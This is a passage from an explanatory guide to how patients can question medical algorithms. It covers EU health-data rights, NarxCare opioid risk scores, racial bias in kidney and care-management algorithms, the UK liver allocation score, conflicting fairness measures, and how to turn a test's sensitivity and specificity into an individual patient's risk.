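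The European Health Data Space, created by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), will let patients see their records online, add information (Article 5) and request corrections (Article 6). Patients' additions will be marked as theirs, and they won't be able to overwrite a clinician's entries. The regulation applies generally from 26 March 2027, according to Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force*, but these rights will cover patient summaries and electronic prescriptions only from 26 March 2029, and images, test results and discharge reports only from 26 March 2031. Until then, Joan has to rely on the GDPR and national law.

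### Running the system again

Correcting the record doesn't automatically correct a result based on it. Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA expressly requires a clinic to run the system again. Under the GDPR, Joan can argue that the rating is itself personal data about her, so a rating calculated from someone else's photograph is inaccurate and the clinic must replace or delete it. The argument is strong for a mix-up like that and weaker for a small error that may not have changed the rating.

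The clinic should change only the corrected data and use the same version of the software, since an update could also change the result. An unchanged result shows that the error didn't affect the output, though the error might still matter to a clinician.

Joan's family doctor, an insurer or another hospital may also have received the old rating. Article 19 of the GDPR entitles her to ask who received the data. She should ask the clinic to send those recipients the new rating as well as the corrected data, because a family doctor who receives only her corrected age may still have "low risk" on file.

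### When the data are right but the patient objects to their use

A patient can also object to a system's use of accurate data, for example to protect their privacy. A correction request would not resolve this objection, because the data are already accurate. Ploug and Holm think future systems may also draw on data about social conditions and social media use.

Lack of consent is often a weak argument, because the GDPR allows health services to use health data for care without consent, and HIPAA allows providers to use records for treatment. In the EU, a patient can make a better argument that the data was irrelevant or went beyond what the purpose required. For example, a clinic would struggle to justify using Joan's social media posts to assess a skin lesion. If the clinic relies on a public task or its legitimate interests as its legal basis, she can also object under Article 21, and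 the clinic must then show compelling grounds to continue. American patients can ask a provider to restrict how it uses their data, but the provider can usually refuse.

Out-of-date information falls between the two complaints. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who asks an emergency department for help with suicidal thoughts. A model rates the patient's need as low because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and the hospital sends the patient back to outpatient care. The diagnosis may be correct, but the patient's complaint is that an old diagnosis counted for more than what they said that day.

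Patients whose consultations are recorded can ask whether the clinic keeps the audio, which company holds it, and whether that company trains its models on it. Capella writes that a Dutch hospital can't use patient data for training or share it with an outside vendor without explicit consent or a legal exemption. Because of the exemption, a vendor that only processes recordings on the hospital's instructions generally needs no separate consent, but using them to train the vendor's own product is much harder to justify. A patient who doesn't want to be recorded should say so before the consultation starts.

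Under the European Health Data Space, patients will be able to restrict clinicians' access to parts of their record, according to the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*. But if an AI system receives a blank in place of a hidden diagnosis, it may treat the patient as if they never had the condition.

### NarxCare

American pain patients have had particular trouble correcting the information software shows about them. Most US states require doctors and pharmacists to check a prescription drug monitoring programme, a state database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each person. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), turns these records into three-digit scores. Clinicians may see the scores next to a patient's height, weight and allergies (Buonora and colleagues, 2023).

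Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains two kinds of score. Narx Scores compare a patient's use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants with that of other people in the state's database. In one example, a patient scores 77 out of 99 for number of prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedative dose and 57 for overlapping prescriptions. Dose counts three times and overlaps twice:

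(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) ÷ 8 = 63

The software then appends the number of active prescriptions, two, as the final digit, which gives 632. Only about 1% of patients score 600 or more. If a mix-up had inflated the figures for prescribers, pharmacies and overlaps, correcting them to 20, 20 and 10 would lower the score to 392 with no change in the patient's opioid dose.

The second kind, the Overdose Risk Score, comes from a statistical model trained on more than 5,000 overdose deaths in one Midwestern state. The 2023 version used nine inputs, all from prescription records, including opioid dose and the numbers of pharmacies and prescribers. It didn't include diagnoses, so the score couldn't account for why a patient needed several doctors.

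**False flags.** WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes what happened to Kathryn, a graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis. On her fourth day in hospital in July 2020, a staff member told her she would get no more opioids, citing high scores in her chart. The hospital discharged her in pain, and her gynaecologist later dropped her because of a NarxCare report. She eventually found that the likely cause was her two dogs' prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and barbiturates, which vets had written and which are recorded under the owner's name. Appriss told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a patient's scores. False flags also affect people with complicated illnesses. WIRED cites a study in which 20% of the patients most likely to be flagged as "doctor shoppers" had cancer, which often requires several specialists.

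Some surprising scores are deliberate. Bamboo Health gives a narcotics score even to patients who have taken only sedatives, to warn clinicians about the danger of combining sedatives with narcotics. Buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, can raise the Overdose Risk Score because the model counts it towards the opioid dose. For confidentiality reasons, methadone from a specialist treatment programme may not appear in the state database. Two people in treatment for opioid addiction could therefore get quite different scores.

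Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* says that patients can't access NarxCare directly. They can ask the state for their prescription data and request corrections, and they can complain to the state medical board if they think a doctor has wrongly refused them a drug. A correction would help someone whose file contained a stranger's prescriptions, but it might not help Kathryn, because the drugs were in fact dispensed under her name. She would need the state to mark them as veterinary, or a doctor willing to read the list and ignore them. HIPAA may not help her against the state either, since it generally doesn't cover the agencies that run these databases. If a hospital used the score to decide her care, she has a better claim to see the hospital's copy. In 2021, a year after her discharge, she was still trying to clear her record.

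Patients have had trouble finding out what data NarxCare scores use. Appriss, now called Bamboo Health, said in promotional material that its model might include medical claims, health records and criminal justice data. It then told WIRED that no state had chosen to add such sources, and it now says that NarxCare has never contained them. Jennifer Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* criticises the use of criminal history, sexual trauma and distance travelled as signs of risk. If the company's current account is right, these criticisms apply to data it advertised but never used, though the criticism of counting a patient's prescribers still applies to the product.

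**Accuracy.** Bamboo Health reported that 75% of the people its model flagged in the training data had died of an overdose. According to the other published rates, the model flagged 57% of the people who died and 19% of those who didn't. These rates produce the 75% figure only if half the people in the calculation had died. For example, a group of 100 deaths and 100 survivors would have 57 correct flags and 19 false ones. But only about 1% of people in the full training data had died, and at that rate only about 3% of flagged patients would have died of an overdose. In a second state, the model wrongly flagged 59% of survivors.

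In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the model from its published description, using California prescription records and national insurance claims. Between 1% and 32% of their flags were correct. They suggest that undisclosed inputs or processing could explain the gap. A difference in how common the outcome was may also explain much of it, since only about 1% of patients in the California data had the outcome they were predicting. They were also predicting who would start addiction treatment rather than who would die of an overdose.

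As of 2026, NarxCare remains in wide use. Bamboo Health says more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use it. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* gives a much higher figure, 52 of 54 monitoring programmes, but this may include states that use the company only to run their databases. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take NarxCare off the market as an improperly labelled medical device. According to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, the FDA rejected the petition on procedural grounds, which left open whether NarxCare is such a device. Wang and colleagues argue that FDA guidance treats software that gives a disease risk score as a device, yet NarxCare has been sold without prior review.

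Bamboo Health has also changed how it describes the Overdose Risk Score. In 2023 it called the score an indicator of the likelihood of an overdose death. It now says the score doesn't predict whether a patient will have one, and lists ten inputs instead of nine. In both the 2023 and current documents, it warns clinicians not to refuse medication because of a score alone. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, Elizabeth Amirault recalls a nurse practitioner in Indiana telling her in 2022, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

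### When a score outweighs the patient's word

In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) uses Kathryn's case to argue that these scores wrong patients even apart from the treatment they lose. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give someone too little credibility. Chronic pain often has no visible cause, so a doctor has to decide whether to believe the patient. Pozzi argues that doctors use the score as a "marker of trustworthiness" to decide. But the score reflects patterns across a population and doesn't show whether this patient is honest, so it is a bad reason to discount her account.

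This makes the data unusually hard to contest. Kathryn's explanation about her dogs was testimony, and a doctor who had seen her score had a reason to take it for an addict's excuse. A companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023), adds that patients may be unable to make sense of what has happened to them. The staff member who stopped Kathryn's opioids mentioned high scores in her chart, but Kathryn had never heard of NarxCare and didn't know what the scores meant.

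Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, replies that doctors already disbelieve patients because of their race or gender, and that people can inspect a well-designed model more closely than a doctor's prejudices. Burns accepts that current opioid scores may not be designed well enough for this. The argument supports building better scores, but it gives Kathryn's doctors no reason to trust the score they had.

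Pozzi doesn't ask doctors to believe everything patients say, and some generalisations are a legitimate part of diagnosis. A highly accurate score could be a fair reason to doubt a patient's account, but on the published figures, most people with a high Overdose Risk Score will not die of an overdose, and the score was not designed to detect lying.

The evidence that scores cause the disbelief is weaker. Pozzi cites a study in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription profiles, unless the patient had an acute condition they could verify. These clinicians may have been reacting to the list of prescriptions, which they could have read without any AI. Some doctors may also believe the patient but refuse anyway because they fear losing their licence or being prosecuted for overprescribing. Correcting the data would help when a doctor trusts the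 score too much, but a frightened doctor may also need a written record of why the score was wrong. Kathryn could bring her state prescription history, with the dogs' drugs marked, and a letter from the vet, so that the doctor has evidence to put on file besides her word.

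## Checking the system for bias

Even if Joan's photograph is sharp and her age is correct, the rating could still be wrong because DermSort works badly on skin like hers. Correcting her record wouldn't fix that. The fault would lie in how the developer built the system or where the clinic uses it, and it would affect many other patients without their knowing.

Three of the thirteen items that Ploug and Holm list concern bias: the training data, the people who labelled it, and any tests for bias. These are a good start, but none expressly covers whether the developer trained the system to predict the wrong thing, which was the cause of two of the best-documented failures.

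### How bias gets in

The simplest cause of bias is a training set with too few people like the patient. A network trained on thousands of melanomas on pale skin and a few dozen on dark skin has had little chance to learn what melanoma looks like on dark skin. Joan should ask how many cancers the training set contained for each skin colour. The total number of pictures is less useful, because 5,000 pictures of harmless moles on dark skin show a network very little about melanoma there.

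More pictures won't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose dermatologists labelled the pictures by eye and missed melanoma more often on dark skin than on pale skin. The network will learn to miss it too. If the developer then tests the network against labels from the same dermatologists, those misses will count as correct answers. Joan therefore needs to know who labelled the pictures and whether biopsies confirmed the labels.

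A proxy label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a hospital may want to know which patients need the most care but have no direct measure of need, so the developer trains the system to predict something the hospital does record, such as cost. To detect this problem, a patient has to ask exactly what outcome the developer trained the system to predict.

Some measurements are also less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, tend to read too high on dark skin, so a system that uses their readings may underestimate how ill a dark-skinned patient is. Only someone who knows which instruments have this problem will spot it in a list of the input data and their sources.

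Finally, a system that worked well where the developer tested it may work badly elsewhere. Kumar and Blaivas (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, report that models trained on images from one maker's full-size machines often lose several percentage points of accuracy on handheld devices or another maker's images. Accuracy here means the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. This becomes a fairness problem if clinics in poorer areas are the ones using the handheld devices. Comparing the equipment and patients in the developer's tests with those at the clinic can help identify this risk.

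### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using its inputs, its scores and patients' later health records, which outside researchers can rarely obtain. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

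The software automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

Race was not one of the software's inputs. The developer had trained it to predict health care costs, and the United States spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients have less access to care. The software predicted these lower costs correctly, so a test of its cost predictions would have found little wrong. But hospitals took lower predicted costs to mean that patients needed less care.

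Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital had made the change when they published this projection. According to Government Technology, they also calculated that considering more than future cost reduced the bias by 84%.

The researchers raised the complaint themselves. Patients had little chance to, because many didn't know that software was making the selection. New York's regulators then wrote to Optum, the UnitedHealth Group company behind the product. They called on it to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. There seems to be no public account of anyone rescoring or compensating the patients the software had passed over.

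### Giving back waiting time for kidneys

Kidney-function equations are much simpler than machine learning, but bias in them led to a remedy that reached thousands of individual patients. Doctors use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function that falls as the kidneys fail. For decades, common equations included a term for race that raised the result for Black patients by about 16–18%, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*. Researchers in the 1990s had found higher creatinine in Black participants and attributed it to greater muscle mass.

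In the United States, a patient on the transplant list starts to build up waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. Suppose a blood test gives an eGFR of 18 without the race term. A white patient would start to build up waiting time, but a Black patient with the same blood test would not, because the race term adds 16% and raises the eGFR to 20.9.

Clinicians, medical students and patients campaigned against the race term for years. In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without it, and in July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, required transplant programmes to stop using race in the calculation. That change didn't help people whom the old equations had already delayed, but a separate policy, described in OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive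 eGFR calculations*, gives Black candidates the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral equation. Precious McCowan, a kidney recipient who sat on OPTN's kidney committee, was among its advocates.

Patients didn't have to complain, because every kidney programme had to search its own list for affected candidates and apply for the time on their behalf, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates got back a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*, which summarises a 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues. The study associated the policy with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. A kidney specialist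 told HCPLive that transplants for other patients didn't fall, but that rates had since levelled off and many people still struggle to get onto the list.

Patients could regain waiting time for a transplant only if the hospital had the old laboratory results it needed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes one hospital where 274 Black patients were eligible. Of these, 109 regained between one month and 21 years each. Another 104 got nothing because their results were missing. The remaining 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

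Few biased systems would be this easy to correct. The equation was public, so anyone with an old blood result could redo the calculation, and an institution can restore lost waiting time. If DermSort missed Joan's melanoma, correcting its rating a year later would not undo the delay.

### The UK liver score

In March 2018 the UK began offering many donated livers through a national scheme that ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. Software calculates the score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It predicts how long the patient would live with the donated liver and how long without a transplant, then subtracts the second figure from the first. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

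The score counts survival only up to five years, because longer follow-up data were not readily available to its developers, so it ignores the decades a young adult could gain from a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that most patients of any age survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with one is about the same for everyone. The ranking then depends almost entirely on how soon a patient would die without a transplant, which tends to put younger patients lower because they usually survive longer without one.

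For Scottish patients aged 60 or over, the model typically predicts about 1,599 days of life with a liver transplant and 263 without. For those aged 25 to 49, it predicts 1,573 and 861. The predicted gain is roughly 1,340 days for the older patients and 710 for the younger ones, although their livers are equally diseased on standard measures.

A patient group pointed out the problem with the five-year cap in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In 2023 Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, took the complaint to the press. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a *Financial Times* investigation. She learned by accident that the score existed, and her liver doctors knew very little about it. She asked the National Health Service (NHS) to explain it and was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. Her doctors couldn't override the score, and there was no way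 to appeal. She worked out how age affected the score from a web app that a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team had built to calculate it.

BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* (2023) gives figures that are less dramatic than its headline. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60. By 2023 they were waiting 156 days longer, so the gap between the age groups, rather than the wait itself, had roughly quadrupled.

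NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defended it by saying that it prevents deaths on the waiting list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* shows that these deaths fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant got no worse. The later record is more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) shows that before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 6–12% in the years since.

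The model also predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. In its first three years, it rarely allocated livers to cancer patients. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's calculations in October 2022, which addressed the cancer problem but left the five-year cap in place.

A wider review followed, and in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) seven patient organisations jointly asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight given to age, include quality of life and publish the calculation in a form patients could follow. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in young adults. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, its statement on the draft report of September 2025, the review recommended that the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted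 variable, and also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's score. The draft acknowledged that the NHS had left some agreed changes undone for more than five years.

Manas (2025) told transplant staff in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by December 2025 the review was complete and moving into implementation. Ian Rowe, one of the two people leading that work, had co-written research criticising the score.

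Meredith got a liver after a three-year wait, according to Totnes Today's *Sarah receives her liver transplant*. Nothing suggests her complaint led to the transplant. A route outside the score has helped some younger patients. When a donor dies after their heart stops, rather than from brain death, the liver goes to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose who gets it. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members and wants it kept until a revised scheme has proved fair.

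### Comparing error rates between groups

If Joan asks whether anyone tested DermSort for bias, the clinic may just say yes, but she needs the counts behind that answer. Suppose that in the developer's test, the system caught 16 of 20 melanomas on dark skin (80%) and 180 of 200 on pale skin (90%). The difference is ten percentage points, but 20 cases are too few to establish that the system is worse at detecting melanoma on dark skin.

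A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For the 16 out of 20 melanomas caught on dark skin, it runs from about 58% to 92%, and for the 180 out of 200 caught on pale skin, from about 85% to 93%. The system might therefore miss four in ten melanomas on dark skin, or it might do as well as on pale skin. A developer who reports "no statistically significant difference" from such a test has mostly shown that the test was too small to detect one. If the system had caught 160 of 200 melanomas on dark skin, the interval would narrow to about 74–85%, and the gap would be hard to dismiss as chance.

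The groups being compared are often small because developers have to divide the test patients again for each characteristic. A test set with 20 melanomas on dark skin may include only three in women under 40. Combining results from several hospitals helps, provided they use the same version of the system.

The comparison also has to use an outcome that matters to patients. The cost-prediction software would have looked fair in a test against bills, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they compared its scores with illness. A useful request from Joan would be:

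> What did the developer train DermSort to predict? How many melanomas on skin like mine did the developer test it on, and how many did it catch? Did biopsies confirm which lesions were cancer? Has this clinic checked its own results by skin colour, age and sex?

A poor answer gives Joan a reason to ask for a doctor's examination, though it doesn't prove that her rating is wrong. If the system is less sensitive in her group, a "low risk" label should reassure her less than it would a patient in another group.

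### Why "unbiased" has no single meaning

Even with complete figures, it may be unclear whether a system is fair, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. For example, a system might screen two groups of 1,000 people, where 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 100 |
| Ill people flagged (sensitivity) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
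| Flagged people who are ill (positive predictive value) | 160 of 320 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 900 (8.9%) |
| Cleared people who are in fact ill | 40 of 680 (5.9%) | 20 of 840 (2.4%) |

The developer can truthfully say that the system catches the same share of illness in both groups and that flagged people are equally likely to be ill in either group. But healthy people in group A can correctly object that they are more than twice as likely to be flagged by mistake as healthy people in group B.

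The arithmetic forces this result. If *p* is the share of a group that is ill, then:

share of healthy people flagged = sensitivity × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value

With sensitivity at 80% and positive predictive value at 50%, the last fraction equals 1. The false alarm rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 8.9% in group B. The developer could raise group B's rate to 20% by flagging more healthy people, but there would then be 180 false alarms and 80 correct flags per 1,000 people in that group, so only 31% of its flags would be right. All three measures can match only if the groups have the same rate of illness or the system makes no false alarms.

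Better engineering can reduce every kind of error, but until false alarms disappear, somebody has to decide which difference between groups matters most. The choice should depend on what a mistake does to the patient. A missed melanoma can kill, so Joan's clinic should care most about equal sensitivity. With an opioid risk score like the one that led to Kathryn losing her pain relief, false flags do much of the harm, so the share of healthy people wrongly flagged deserves more weight. Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, because hospitals used the score to decide who got help. A clinic that picks its measure only after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes its system look fair.

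The illness rates may also be wrong. If doctors underdiagnose group B, its true rate could be closer to 20%, and the system's apparent 80% sensitivity would leave out everyone with undiagnosed illness.

When treatment is scarce, people also disagree about what the system should achieve. The British Liver Trust describes three goals the NHS considered for allocating livers: treat the sickest first, choose those who will live longest afterwards, or choose those who gain the most extra life. A different patient would get the liver under each goal. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any change in favour of one group would put another at a disadvantage. That's true when the supply of livers is fixed, but it doesn't justify the five-year cap, which makes the score a poor measure of the goal the NHS chose.

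### Rerunning one patient's case

Figures for groups of patients don't show whether bias affected a particular patient. To check this, Ploug and Holm suggest running that patient's case again with modified input data. The clinic changes one characteristic, keeps everything else the same and compares the results. It can also have a different system or a clinician assess the original case.

The test would have worked on the old kidney equations. Changing "Black" to "non-Black" would have lowered the eGFR in the example above from 20.9 to 18, showing the patient that the race term was delaying the start of their waiting time.

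Researchers have used the same method on language models, which can respond to any detail in a patient's description. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. The models received each case without any social description and in 31 other versions that described the patient's race, income, housing, sexuality or gender identity, with the clinical details unchanged. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

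*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) tested how four language models responded to subtler changes in patients' messages: typing errors, uncertain or dramatic wording, and altered gender markers. These changes made the models about 7–9% more likely to advise patients to manage at home. The models also made more mistakes with women's cases than men's, even after the researchers removed explicit references to gender.

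Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the effects may now be larger or smaller. Patients who use a chatbot can try the test themselves by describing the same symptoms with a different age, sex or income. They should repeat each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

A system may still be biased even if changing the patient's stated race doesn't change its result. The cost-prediction software had no race field, and its bias came from using past spending. A postcode, insurance type, name or way of writing can also stand in for race or class. Changing only the word "Black" leaves these details in place, but changing them all creates a different patient, and it is then hard to say which differences could fairly affect the result.

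A changed result may be medically justified, because age and sex affect the risk of many diseases. A 70-year-old's lesion may warrant a different rating from a 30-year-old's, for example, but the clinic would have to show that the size of the difference matches the medical evidence.

Images are even harder to test, because the clinic can easily change Joan's age in DermSort, but her skin colour is part of the photograph. Darkening the skin with editing software changes the contrast between the skin and the lesion, and may change the lesion's apparent colour and border, so the system might react to the editing. Networks can also pick up signs of a patient's background that people don't notice, so an edited picture may still contain them. For Joan, a comparison with photographs of real, biopsied lesions on similar skin would be more informative, and an examination by a dermatologist would be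 quicker.

### What discrimination law adds

In the United States, the federal regulation *45 C.F.R. § 92.210* bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Programmes must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The rule, which implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, also covers tools that don't use AI, such as triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

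DermSort uses age, so an American clinic would have to identify the system and consider the risk. A system that received only the photograph would be a harder case, because it is debatable whether a picture of skin "measures" race or colour. The duty to look for risks does not cover software that uses none of the listed characteristics, even if its other inputs act as proxies for them, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

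The rule remained in force in 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A Federal Register notice of 2 June (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the regulation stands. But a transgender patient who believes a tool disadvantages them can no longer expect the federal health department to treat this as sex discrimination under the regulation.

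Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025, but enforcement is uncertain. The American College of Radiology warned that year that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had left the health department's intentions unclear. An executive order in April 2025 also directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that disadvantage a group unintentionally. Most algorithmic bias is unintentional, including the cost-prediction software's bias against Black patients.

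European law has fewer rules specific to clinical software. The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, but for most medical devices that duty starts only in August 2028. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 bans age discrimination against adults in services, but it allows different treatment that is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. NHS Blood and Transplant could argue that preventing deaths on the waiting list is legitimate. A younger patient could reply that a cap chosen because longer-term data were hard to get is not a proportionate way to achieve it.

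An American patient can complain to the health department's Office for Civil Rights, normally within 180 days. Section 92.210 doesn't entitle her to the developer's test results or require the clinic to rerun her case, so she may have to complain without the figures that would prove her claim. She can still name the tool, describe what happened and ask the office to find out whether the clinic ever assessed the tool for bias.

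## Reading performance figures for one patient

Suppose Joan's clinic defends her "low risk" rating by telling her that DermSort had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% in testing. This means that it flagged 95% of people with skin cancer and cleared 70% of people without it. To work out the chance that she has cancer despite her rating, Joan needs to combine these figures with how common skin cancer is among people like her.

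### From published figures to a personal risk

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose doctors refer 10,000 people to clinics that use DermSort, and 5% of those people have skin cancer.

1. 500 people have cancer and 9,500 don't.
2. The system flags 95% of the 500, which is 475, and misses the other 25.
3. It clears 70% of the 9,500, which is 6,650, and wrongly flags 2,850.
4. In total it clears 6,675 people, of whom 25 have cancer, or 1 in 267.

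An average patient's risk therefore falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 267, which most people would call low. But Joan told the nurse that her lesion had grown, and DermSort never received that information. Suppose a dermatologist who knew her history would have put her risk at 20% before seeing any rating. Of 10,000 people with that history, 2,000 have cancer, and the system misses 100 of them. It also clears 5,600 of the 8,000 without cancer. Joan is one of the 5,700 people cleared, of whom 100 have cancer, so her risk is 1 in 57.

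The system may also be less sensitive for people with skin like hers. If it catches only 80% of their cancers, the risks rise again:

| Sensitivity in the patient's group | 5% risk before the rating | 20% risk before the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 of 6,675 (1 in 267) | 100 of 5,700 (1 in 57) |
| 80% | 100 of 6,750 (about 1 in 68) | 400 of 6,000 (1 in 15) |

There is a shortcut for anyone who prefers odds:

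odds of cancer after being cleared = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

At 95% sensitivity, the multiplier is 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or 1/14. Joan's 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 1/14 gives odds of 1 to 56, which is a risk of 1 in 57. At 80% sensitivity, the multiplier is 1/3.5, so the same "low risk" label is much weaker evidence.

This arithmetic is right only if DermSort's error rates are the same whether the risk beforehand is 5% or 20%, and they may not be. Growing cancers might be more obvious in a photograph, which would make Joan's risk lower than 1 in 57. But some melanomas lack the usual dark colour, and if growth is the main clue to these, the system may miss more of them, which would make her risk higher. The history also has to be information that DermSort hasn't already used. It used Joan's age, so raising her starting risk because of her age and then applying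 the rating would count her age twice.

### A good average and a strong case

The clinic can truthfully tell Joan that 99.6% of the people its system clears don't have cancer. Her own risk could still be 1 in 15, because the 99.6% covers everyone cleared, most of whom had little chance of cancer to begin with. Of all the people the system rated, 95% didn't have cancer.

The guideline on suspected cancer from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence used a risk of 3%, or 1 in 33, as the general threshold for recommending urgent referral of adults, which can serve as a rough standard here. Joan's risk of 1 in 15 is more than twice that, while 1 in 57 is below it. Her risk before the rating was 20%, far above the threshold, so a doctor who had taken her history would have had reason to refer her, but the clinic discharged her based on the rating alone.

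Joan therefore has a better argument than the bare error rate that Ploug and Holm dismiss. She can accept every published figure and still point out that the system lacked an important fact about her. She doesn't have to prove that her starting risk was 20%. At 10%, her risk after being cleared would be 1 in 127 with 95% sensitivity, and about 1 in 33 with 80%. She could write:

> DermSort rated my lesion low risk from a photograph and my age, without the information that the lesion has grown. Please ask a dermatologist to estimate my risk with that included.

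Other headline figures can mislead Joan. In the example, DermSort gives the right answer for 7,125 of 10,000 people, an "accuracy" of 71%. A program that cleared everybody would be 95% accurate but miss every cancer. Instead of accuracy, researchers often report the AUROC, which measures how reliably a system scores ill people above healthy ones (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). It is useful for comparing systems, but Joan can't calculate her risk from it because it doesn't depend on the threshold used to discharge her.

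### What to ask about the test

Joan's calculation is only as good as the sensitivity and specificity she puts into it, so she should find out where they came from:

- **On whom and where?** The developer may have tested DermSort on patients at a specialist hospital with an expensive camera, while Joan's nurse used a phone.
- **Against what standard?** Even if biopsies confirmed the cancers, doctors rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless. If the developer counted every lesion without a biopsy as healthy, some missed cancers are hidden among the correct answers.
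- **At which threshold?** A clinic that sets its own threshold changes both figures.
- **Which version?** The published test may describe software that the clinic has since replaced, or an update that it hasn't installed.
- **How long ago?** Patients and equipment change.

The threshold can matter as much as the software. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 98% and cut specificity to 55%, the system would miss 10 cancers instead of 25 among the original 10,000 people, but it would flag 4,765 people instead of 3,325. That is 96 extra dermatology appointments for each extra cancer found. A clinic might reasonably decide that this is too many to justify using the lower threshold for everyone, but it could still use it for people with a worrying history.

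### Epic's sepsis model

A sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals shows how much the answers to these questions can change. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released the model in 2018. It gave hospital patients a sepsis score from 0 to 100.

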